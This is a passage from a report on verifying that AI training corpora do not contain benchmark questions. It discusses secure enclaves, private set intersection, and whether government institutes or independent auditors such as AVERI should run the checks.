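To rule this out with hardware, the developer would have to train the model inside enclaves that record every document they receive. A frontier training run uses many thousands of linked GPUs, but the published trials used one. Trask and colleagues describe secure clusters of many machines as a next step.

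The developer could also run its side of the PSI protocol in an enclave on its own computers. The attestation would show that the program had rebuilt the published hash tree and included every n-gram in the list it sent. Neither side would have to give its plain text to the other or to a host. A developer that broke into the enclave could falsify the result, but the cryptography would still hide the questions. The combined method would use about as many resources as PSI alone and would still find mostly exact copies.

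The combination seems the better choice for an evaluator that mainly wants to keep its questions secret. An evaluator more worried about reworded questions needs the enclave to read both texts.

### Who could run the check

An enclave check doesn't require trusting anyone to read both datasets, but someone still has to keep the questions, review the program, register each run and publish the result. Government institutes and independent auditors are the obvious candidates.

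In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) advises evaluators to keep part of every benchmark private. It considers impartial third parties, including members of the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES), well suited to hold this data and run the tests. NAAIMES (2026) has also published best practices for third-party evaluators, whom it calls crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. ISED adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. Its advice has no legal force, and ISED does not ask developers to open their corpora to a check.

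AVERI is one possible independent auditor. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded it to set standards for AI audits. AVERI's proposed levels of assurance rise with the auditor's access, so an auditor that had seen only a model's answers would offer less assurance than one that had also checked the training data.

One institute could hold the questions while another organisation hosts the enclave, so that no single body controls the whole check. If the enclave's program is public, anyone can rebuild it and compare its hash with the attestation, and a single honest auditor who finds a difference can warn the others.

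Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private benchmarks make independent verification harder. If only one institute holds the questions, other researchers can't repeat its tests or check the questions for mistakes. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor examine a random sample of the questions. If 5% of the questions in a large test were faulty, a sample of 100 would include at least one faulty question about 99.4% of the time. But one more organisation would then know those 100 questions.

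The organisational work may be harder than the computing. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler procedures as well as better infrastructure. A standard, public comparison program would help, because lawyers and security engineers could review it once instead of before every check.

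Developers would also have to agree to take part. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful. To check for contamination, evaluators would need that access to include the training corpus, or at least a program that can read it.
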